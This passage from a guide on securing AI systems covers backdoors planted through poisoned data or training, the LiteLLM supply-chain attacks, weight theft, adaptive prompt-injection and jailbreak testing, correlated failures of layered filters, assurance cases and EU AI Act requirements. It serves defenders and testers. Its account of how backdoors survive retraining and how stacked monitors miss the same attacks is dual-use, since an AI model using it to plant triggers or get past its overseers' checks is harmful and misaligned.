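| Pr[T(h′) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1] | is negligible,

meaning that the test does hardly better than guessing. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For one type of classifier, they are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also rely on. For the other, a network with a single hidden layer, the assumption concerns finding a hidden pattern in random data.

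Both types are much simpler than a modern language model, so the second result doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) tries to extend the idea. Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the second result, because a data supplier who controls only labels has less power than a trainer who controls the random numbers. The bank may be able to reconstruct a trigger rule planted by a data supplier, but it can't count on finding one planted by the trainer.

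The result also undermines any promise that a classifier was trained with a robust method. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs, can neutralise the backdoor if the owner knows how large the attacker's alterations are. But a trainer who knows how much noise the owner will add can design the backdoor to use larger alterations.

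A more direct remedy is for the trainer to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers supplied by the buyer or generated jointly by several independent servers. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training alone. The buyer must also be able to specify the procedure, and many buyers hire a trainer because they can't.

### Fine-tuning, libraries, tools and memory

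A company may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Here too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. With an 8-billion-weight model, Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and saw little effect on the attack's success. In 161 runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their backdoor reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often issued the malicious command without the trigger, which made the backdoor much easier to find.

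Attackers can also target the supply chain of the software around the model. LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many developers use to connect their programs to AI models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In March, attackers got in through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its releases. The company responded with isolated build environments and stricter checks. Then, on October 21, its own pipeline ["built, signed and published"] a malicious version, according to LiteLLM (2026).

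Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the October attack on LiteLLM to a master key in a file that the company published by accident in May. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release and a third's to delete records. Requiring two people to approve a release gave no protection because one attacker controlled both accounts.

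The malicious version was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. It stole credentials whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. It could therefore have run on the machine that stored the email assistant's checkpoint without sending the assistant any messages.

Tool descriptions and stored memory are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary text. The company should keep a copy of each tool description it has approved and disable the tool if the supplier changes the text. Replacing the model won't remove a malicious instruction from an agent's memory, so each memory entry should keep the label and address of its source. The owner can then delete everything that came from the same source as the instruction.

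### What each safeguard does about tampering

| Safeguard | Effect on tampering | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Detect it, if someone compares them with what should be there | That the recorded source is honest |
| Signed weights and datasets | Detect changes made after signing; otherwise only assign responsibility | That the signed file is sound |
| Component inventory | Only assigns responsibility and speeds up the response | That a listed component is safe |
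| Limits on each source's influence | Prevent attacks that rely on few sources | That apparently separate sources are independent |
| Clean retraining | Removes some backdoors | That it has removed a particular one |
| Hardware attestation | Detects unapproved software or weights, and can stop them from running usefully | That the approved version is sound |

**Provenance records** document where a component came from and how it was built. FutureSearch (2026) found that the malicious version in the March attack on LiteLLM had no matching release in the project's public source code. In October, the build records for one form of the release listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", which adds a hyphen to the real name, "BerriAI/litellm". Automatically comparing these details with the official project before installation might have stopped either installation, but if nobody checks the records,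 they are useful only for investigating afterwards.

A signature lets a buyer check that a file is exactly the one the supplier signed. It will expose someone who swaps the weights on a download server, but not a supplier who signs poisoned weights or an attacker who takes over the signing process, as the October attacker did.

**A component inventory** lists every library, model and dataset in a system, with its version. On October 21, an inventory would have let a company immediately find the affected machines and cancel their credentials. Speed mattered because the attacker was trying stolen logins within about four and a half hours of the malicious version's release.

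**Limits on each source's influence** have to be absolute amounts rather than percentages. If each website could provide up to 1% of a 260-billion-token collection, an attacker who controlled one site could contribute 2.6 billion tokens, and 420,000 were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The limit must cover the amount of text as well as the number of pages, because an attacker can lengthen a page they control. Even a strict limit per website does little against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites.

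The scanner's developer could enforce a stronger limit by dividing the training photographs into 25 groups by supplier, training a separate model on each group, and taking a majority vote. One dishonest supplier would then control only one vote. If the vote were 20 to 5 for "weapon", an attacker would have to corrupt 8 more suppliers to reverse the result. But each model would learn from fewer photographs and would probably be less accurate.

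The evidence on **clean retraining** is mixed. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on people's preferences switched off a backdoor from fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models lost more of it during clean training. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, and in their largest model the file-path backdoor was about as effective after the last stage of clean training as after the first (92.7% against 92.0%). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoors can survive further training. A mild preference and a fixed command may respond differently to clean training. An owner therefore can't assume that retraining has worked. Starting again from random weights is safer, provided the new data and software are clean.

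**Hardware attestation** uses a chip that computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a built-in key. The company's token program could check that fingerprint before giving the assistant access to any mail, so an altered assistant would get none. However, if the company had already approved poisoned weights, their fingerprint would match.

None of these safeguards can establish that a model from a dishonest trainer is safe, so a company that buys a model should still limit the model's permissions and check its actions from outside the model.

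### Stolen weights

An attacker can also steal the weights without changing the system. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, define five security levels for protecting weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

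A thief who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would do the most damage, as Mądry and colleagues did during training. The thief can also test attacks privately on the stolen copy, so the first message sent to the real assistant may already work. A company that uses openly published weights faces the same risks from the start.

Attacks developed using stolen weights may also work on the next version of the model, so replacing the stolen model may not be enough. After a theft, the owner should update the threat model to assume that attackers have the weights, then repeat the security tests on that assumption.

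## Testing under attack and reading the result

When a security test finds no successful attack, either the system resists the attacks that matter or the testers didn't try them. The two cases can look the same in a test report, and researchers working on image classifiers repeatedly mistook incomplete testing for robustness.

### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

Running a published list of attacks is the easiest way to test a defence, but a defence that stops those attacks may stop little else, because its designers could read the list too. A real attacker studies the defence and then looks for something it doesn't stop. Security researchers call an attack designed this way an adaptive attack.

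Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference accepted that year. The developers claimed that their classifiers would resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences disrupted the search that standard attacks use to find damaging alterations, but the alterations still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers set for the attacker. One of the other two defences was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the claims they made for it held up.

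Developers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences and defeated every one using only existing techniques. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

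Fixed sets of attacks can still overstate how robust a defence is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench scores, succeeded at most 52% of the time against a new defence, while an attack fitted to that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. A buyer should therefore read a RobustBench score as an upper limit on accuracy under attack. Defences for language models show the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed against up to half of adaptive ones.

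### Running the test

Before anyone attacks the system, the buyer and the testers should write down the property being tested, the attacker they assume and what counts as a violation. The last is easy to get wrong. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an agent's proposed actions. Some of the filters could answer "review", which passed the decision to a person. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as stopping the action.

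The buyer and testers should also set the number of attempts, the time allowed and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, a team that wants the system to pass can stop testing while the results look good.

Testers need everything the attacker has under the threat model, which usually includes the design, the system prompt, the security policy and a copy to practise on. This also applies to designs that don't rely on the model's judgement. FIDES stopped every injection in its developers' test, but they used one fixed attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a tougher protocol for such designs, in which the attacker knows the policy and can also target the labels and the people who approve exceptions. The paper leaves open whether these designs will withstand strong adaptive attacks or fail as earlier defences did.

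Testing needs both automated search and skilled people. A program can try thousands of variations overnight and repeat the test after every software update, but people still find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded every time.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A buyer who tests a strong model only with attacks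 developed on a weak one will therefore learn little about its security.

Testers should develop their attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the tasks they practised on. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes such a test on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks in AgentDojo, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

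Testers should attack the whole system as users will get it, including its filters, tools and approval screens. Recording which model version answers each call is useful because the version can change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches, Yang's provider served a version of one model other than the one requested, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field in each call's record. When an attack seems to succeed, testers should replay it against an untouched copy of the system to rule out a fault in the test software.

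A test report should give the system's ordinary performance alongside the attack results. For an agent, this means the share of tasks it completes, how often it asks for approval and how long it takes, compared with the same agent without its protections. The report should also give separate attack results for each kind of harm. In CAISI's tests, the five attacker goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Running the malicious program was among the most harmful goals and also had a high success rate, but an average over all five doesn't show this.

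### What no successes in 300 tries can establish

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

For *n* attempts without a success, 3/*n* is a good approximation once *n* is more than about 30.

If some attempts succeed, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing that many successes or fewer is 5%. Garby and colleagues recorded two successful attacks in 1,296 attacked runs of their agent, Randori, a rate of 0.15% with an upper bound of about 0.5%.

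| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% | 9.8% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1,296 | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 15,000 | 0% | 0.02% |

All these bounds assume that attempts are independent, which is seldom true in real tests. Randori's 1,296 runs covered only 144 combinations of a task and an attack, and both successes came from the same combination. If repeated runs of a combination tend to have the same result, it's safer to count combinations instead of runs. One success in 144 gives an upper bound of about 3%, more than six times the bound from counting runs.

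Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, because the calculation uses no information about other attackers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that a program that recombined stock sentences got past a screening model in 3% of 300 attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. A different program, which rewrote each request in its own words, got past the same model 19% of the time, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. That rate is far above the first program's interval, which was a fair estimate only of the first program's chances.

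The last row of the table has the same limitation. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive language model made 15,000 attacks on a system that used ordinary code to check the defended model's replies, and that no secret leaked. That's encouraging, but the attacks weren't independent, because they built on one another, and all came from one attacking system.

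Going from 300 clean attempts to 600 lowers the bound from 1% to 0.5%. Hiring another team with different methods for the second 300 would usually be a better use of the testing budget, since that team might find that the rate for some attackers is far above 1%.

### Why the miss rates of two filters don't simply multiply

Adding a second filter may help less than designers often expect, because the attacks that get past the first filter may be harder than average to catch. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. But if the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 10% × 60% = 6%, six times as many.

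In general, if the filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the independent case. In the example, the second term adds 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

Yang measured this for filters on agents' actions, using 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5%. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 hand-written rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the language models, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

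Nobody was trying to beat Yang's filters, so the results don't show that two different kinds of filter fail independently. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, which leaves the language model as the only protection. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for.

A filter's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. Yet the new rules caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through.

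### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model: a separate screening model, two filters for unusual text, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote across several slightly altered copies of the prompt. An adaptive attacker who knew about the safeguards tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs.

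Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time. The screening model reduced this to 3%, and the voting method reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference on their own.

With the screening model in place, so few attacks succeeded that the researchers couldn't tell what the other six safeguards added, so they also attacked those six as a group. Multiplying the attacker's success rates against each of the six gives a predicted success rate of about 14% against the group. That figure is low mainly because the calculation treats five nearly useless safeguards as five separate obstacles. A more careful prediction, which counts only the requests on which the attacker had beaten each of the six separately, gives 47.3%. The actual success rate was 57.3%. The best single safeguard of the six let through 64.7%, so the group improved on it by 7.4 percentage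 points, less than half the 17.4 points implied by the more careful prediction.

The researchers also measured how closely the safeguards' failures matched. For pairs that didn't include the screening model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations mostly reflect that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than weaknesses the safeguards share. That difference between requests accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards. Even when the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had an average correlation of 0.62. A designer therefore can't use the correlations to choose two safeguards that would work well together.

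The study has substantial limits. It covers single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and uses two older open-weight models and one set of harmful requests. On the other model, Llama-2, the attack succeeded too rarely for the correlations to mean much, though the group of six again did worse than predicted from its parts (6.3% against 1.3%). The exact figures probably don't transfer to a current commercial system. But safeguards can interact in any system, so it still seems necessary to test a stack by attacking the whole of it rather than calculating its strength from tests of its layers.

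### Signs of a false pass

If giving the attacker more power doesn't raise the success rate, something is probably wrong with the test. Carlini and colleagues advise testers of image classifiers to gradually increase how much the attacker may change the image. The success rate should keep rising and eventually reach 100%, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. Testers can test the email assistant similarly by letting the attacker write the employee's own requests. If the assistant still never sends anything it shouldn't, the test software may be failing to deliver the attacks.

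Athalye and colleagues list related warning signs. An attacker who can't see inside the model may do better than one who can, or random guessing may find failures that a careful search missed.

A test should also be able to detect a flaw that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends building a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and running the same evaluation on it. For the email assistant, the company could switch off the label checks and repeat the attacks. If the attacks still fail, they never tested the label checks, and their failure with the checks on is very little evidence that the checks work.

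Another bad sign is that only the developers have tested the defence. After months of work, even honest developers can easily take a failed attack as proof that their defence works, when the attack may just have had a bug. Outside checks are rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

A system can also appear secure because it refuses almost every prompt, including harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards let through only about 2% of attacks on Vicuna-7B, but it also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts (99.5%), compared with 16% for the model on its own.

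Blocking an attack isn't always useful. On Llama-2, one detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A detector's benefit is better measured by the difference in successful attacks between the protected and unprotected systems on the same prompts.

Finally, readers should check how the testers counted unclear results. In the same study, the language model that graded the answers returned no grade for 240 of 8,003. A second grader classified 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Counting missing grades as failed attacks would have lowered the reported attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

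### Accept, reject or narrow the use

A test with any of these signs can't support acceptance, and neither can one whose attacker was weaker than the threat model allows. The testers have to repair it and run it again. If the test is sound, the buyer can apply the following rule to each property:

- **Accept** if the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is within the permitted rate and the system still does its ordinary job well enough. If the requirement permits no failures, there must be no violations in the test *and* a reason in the design to expect none, such as a check in ordinary code.
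- **Narrow the permitted use** if the system misses this standard because of something the owner can remove, such as a tool, a source of input or a group of users. The testers then attack the narrower system afresh.
- **Reject** if the system misses the standard and no narrower use is both safe enough and worth having.

Suppose the email assistant goes through 29 full campaigns. Nobody gets it to send mail without the required approval, and ordinary code checks every recipient, so the company can accept it for sending. But one campaign distorts a summary of other people's mail. The assistant fails this part of the test because, although one success in 29 is 3.4%, the upper bound is about 15%, which exceeds the permitted 10%.

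The company may want to run a few more campaigns to bring the bound down. One success in 46 would have been good enough if the plan had been to run 46 from the start, but adding 17 campaigns after seeing a bad result gives the assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 10% would pass the original test 4.7% of the time. With the second chance it would pass 7.2% of the time, and each further chance would raise that figure.

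Narrowing the assistant's use is more honest and probably more useful. If the successful campaign relied on mail from a stranger, the company could limit summaries to mail from people the employee has written to before, and list other messages by sender and subject only. A team that knows about the limit would then run 29 new campaigns, perhaps posing as a known contact or putting its text in a message that a colleague forwards. If the employee mostly answers strangers, as in a press office, the limit would remove most of the benefit, and the company should not use the assistant for summaries until a better version passes.

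## Making the case to an assessor and keeping it valid after release

The company has accepted the email assistant for sending mail and has narrowed the mail it may summarise. People who took no part in the testing, such as a customer's auditor, an insurer or a regulator, may now have to judge those decisions. Given only the threat model, the code reviews and the test report, they would have to work out which claim each document supports and what would follow if it were wrong. An assurance case sets this out as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting.

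### A short case for the email assistant

For the sending requirement, for example, the claim is that no outsider covered by the threat model can make the assistant send mail to a colleague the employee hasn't named or approved, or to an outside address before the employee has approved the full text. The case assumes that only the employee can use the employee's account, and that the mail server and operating system work correctly.

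The argument has four steps and uses invented evidence. If all four steps are true, the claim follows no matter what the model writes, so the argument makes no assumptions about the model.

| Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every message the assistant sends passes through the checkpoint, a small program outside the model. | The mail server accepts the assistant's messages only with a token that the checkpoint holds. Testers with full control of the assistant's virtual machine found no way round it. | They may have overlooked a route. |
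| 2. The checkpoint refuses any colleague the employee has neither named nor approved. | Two engineers reviewed all 400 lines of the checkpoint. | Both may have missed the same mistake. |
| 3. The checkpoint refuses outside mail unless the employee has approved that exact text. | A program altered one character in each of 10,000 approved messages, and the checkpoint refused them all. | Employees may approve text without reading it. |
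| 4. Neither the model nor an outsider can change the checkpoint, the approved list or the approval screen. | Only three administrators have permission to change them. | An attacker may steal an administrator's password. |

None of the 29 test campaigns produced a forbidden message, which supports the claim as a whole. The company also ran some attacks with the checkpoint switched off, and mail got out, so the test could detect a violation.

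An assessor should look for a way the claim could be false even if all this evidence is true. Here, calendar invitations provide one. When the assistant accepts an invitation, the calendar server sends the organiser a reply without involving the mail server. An outsider could therefore get a message out of the assistant that never passes through the checkpoint. The testers missed this because they only watched the mail server. The company would have to either send calendar replies through the checkpoint or remove the assistant's permission to accept invitations, and then test step 1 again.

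Writing down the doubts also helps the company decide what to check next. If the four steps establish the claim, the probability that the claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is false, even if the mistakes are related. If an assessor's doubt is 5% for step 1 and 1% for each of the others, the chance that the claim is false is at most 8%. A third review of the code could remove at most one percentage point of that doubt, while a better search for other routes could remove up to five. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out the chance that the argument itself has a gap.

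The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and this can make the case worthless. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about accidents) was full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. One protection is to pay somebody outside the project to write the best case against the claim.

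The summary requirement needs a separate case, and its argument is weaker because code cannot check whether a summary is fair. The evidence would instead be 29 new attack campaigns against the narrowed assistant. Even if none succeeded, an assessor would have to assume that real attackers resemble the testers and that the model in use is the one the testers attacked.

### What Article 15 requires

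Article 15 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. It covers accuracy and resistance to attack in separate paragraphs, whereas the 2019 guidelines put them under one heading.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness. It says a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. It says a system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

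In Article 15, robustness mainly concerns chance failures, and what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness comes under cybersecurity. A builder therefore needs two sets of evidence. In the invented airport test, the scanner missed 0.8% of randomly arranged bags, which is evidence for paragraph 4. But 60% of the bags had at least one arrangement that fooled it, which is evidence for paragraph 5. A supplier who reports only the first figure as "robustness" uses the word correctly under the Act, but omits the evidence about smugglers who arrange a bag to fool the scanner.

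The split can also leave work undone inside a company. If the machine-learning team takes robustness and the IT department takes cybersecurity, the first may test blurred images while the second checks passwords and networks, and nobody tests prompt injection. One person should be responsible for attacks on the model. The two teams will often need the same tests. A colleague's email saying "please forward this to everyone" might make the assistant send a confidential attachment to the whole company by accident, and an attacker could write the same sentence on purpose.

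The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits agents awkwardly, because an employee who tricks the assistant into opening a colleague's salary file is authorised to use the assistant but not to open the file. A builder would be unwise to leave out such attacks just because the phrase may not cover them.

### Which systems, and from when

The email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but a change of use could make it so. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which depends chiefly on a system's intended use. If the personnel department used the assistant to rank job applications, it would fall under employment, one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. Having a manager make the final decision wouldn't change this. Splitting the work between several agents wouldn't either, because the guidelines assess linked systems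 as a whole.

A company that repurposes an assistant like this can become its legal "provider", with a provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, then requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a buyer should check for such a clause before signing.

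Airport scanners probably fall under separate aviation-security law. Such sector laws are expected under the amendment to eventually adopt requirements corresponding to those of the Act, including Article 15.

The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
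|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also clarifies a grace period, under which a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider an incentive to keep a weak design, because replacing it with a safer one brings the full set of duties.

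Some products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. If such a product meets that Act's conditions, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A builder who takes this route should still keep the evidence on attacks against the model, because buyers will need it.

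### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 doesn't explain how to do any of this. Companies can follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The standard meant for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, published as a draft in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC are the two bodies the Commission asked to write the standards for high-risk systems. The draft arranges the work in this order:

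1. Determine the relevant circumstances, meaning the system's context, its assets and how people will deploy it.
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which risks matter and which to accept.
5. Select and implement measures.
6. Test the system and compare the results with acceptance criteria.

The provider has to document the results throughout. The process is close to ordinary threat modelling, except that the provider looks for weaknesses before looking for attackers. The two searches depend on each other, and the draft requires links between them, so a provider will probably go back and forth.

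Its main threat classes follow Article 15: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Data poisoning includes tampering with material that the system retrieves while running, so a stranger who plants text in the company's database could be poisoning data even though nobody trains on that text. An adversarial example contains only a small change to the input, which would exclude a shoe on top of a pistol, but the wider term "model evasion" has no such limit. A model flaw is a weakness in the model's design or configuration, whether or not anyone attacks it.

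For each of these classes, the draft groups measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The table applies all five to an instruction injected into the email assistant's mail.

| Measure | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the attack from working | The checkpoint refuses unapproved recipients |
| Detect | Notice attempts and successes | The software raises an alert when refusals suddenly increase |
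| Respond | Act while the attack is under way | The assistant stops sending and only saves drafts |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | Engineers correct a source that they had wrongly labelled as trusted |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Daily caps and narrow permissions stay in place |

The separation is useful because teams tend to put all their effort into prevention. A designer who fills in five rows per threat will notice if nobody knows how to respond. But the draft doesn't apply the five headings to threats against generative models, which include language models. It covers those threats in one clause of about a page and gives the other classes about eleven pages. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but offers the builder of an email assistant much less guidance than the builder of a scanner.

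The testing part addresses several weaknesses that have spoiled past evaluations. Its clauses cover the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team tests that combine methods, and the changes in a system's life that trigger testing. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so a provider needs other standards for problems such as stolen passwords.

### What a supplier can claim in October 2026

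prEN 18282 is still a draft and its text may change, so no supplier can yet claim conformity with a finished version. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the standard as unpublished, with a publication date of 12 January 2027.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A week later, an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reported that the other standards were still in development.

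A supplier's announcement that it follows EN 18286 does not assure a buyer that its product is secure. EVS, the Estonian standards body, links the standard especially to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers how a provider organises its work. The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. A supplier can have well-run procedures for approving releases and still sell an assistant that follows instructions from unauthorised people.

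EN 304 223, from ETSI, a third European standards body, can also help in the meantime. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, with 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the company could use it for the email assistant now, but following it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

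The US institute NIST takes a more modular approach, and its documents are voluntary. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which relates AI to the outcomes in its general cybersecurity framework. It is also developing "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. ETSI's list is the easier starting point for a small company, while a company that already uses NIST's catalogue would probably find the overlays more practical. With either one, a company still needs requirements written for its particular system.

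### Who should set the pass mark?

A critic could object that standards like prEN 18282 prescribe steps but let providers choose what counts as success. A provider could identify every threat, hire good testers, decide to accept that strangers can distort summaries in 30% of campaigns, meet that figure and document everything properly. The draft also lets providers replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify this in writing.

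The objection is stronger because providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses other than biometrics, so nobody outside the company would have to approve the 30% before release. Laux and colleagues' complaint about the original proposal for the Act applies here too.

The draft claims to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with several others and is too short to set suitable pass marks for every kind of high-risk system.

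Defenders of this approach reply that the right threshold depends on the use. A 1% chance of failure might be acceptable for one deliberately packed bag at a checkpoint with other protections, but it would be far too high for each of the 1,000 messages an outsider can send to the assistant. A standard that fixed the attacker, the number of tries and the threshold would soon be out of date, and developers would train their models to pass its test. Under a limit of 2% in 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks, Claude Opus 5 would have passed at 2.0% and Gemini 4 Argon would have failed at 2.3%, although the difference means almost nothing.

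This reply seems right about a general standard, but it doesn't follow that the provider alone should choose the threshold. A standard could require every provider to state, before testing, who the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets, what failure rate is acceptable and why. The Act already requires part of this, since Article 13 says the instructions for a high-risk system must give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. Where many buyers use similar systems for the same job, as airports do, a sector regulator could set a numerical threshold.

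Disclosure mostly helps buyers. A job applicant ranked by an assistant will probably never read its instructions and can't choose to be ranked by a different one. There is a good argument for having a public body review the threshold for such systems as well as the paperwork.

### Changes that require new tests

Whatever the threshold, the evidence applies to one version of a system in one setting, so the owner should list in advance the changes that would require reviewing the case again.

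| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Any result that depended on how the model behaves | All the summary campaigns, the sending tests, and the tests of ordinary work |
| New tool | The list of ways that data can leave | The threat model, the search for routes round the checkpoint, and attacks aimed at the tool |
| New data source | The labels, and the list of people who can write to trusted data | A check of who can add text to it, then campaigns that use it |
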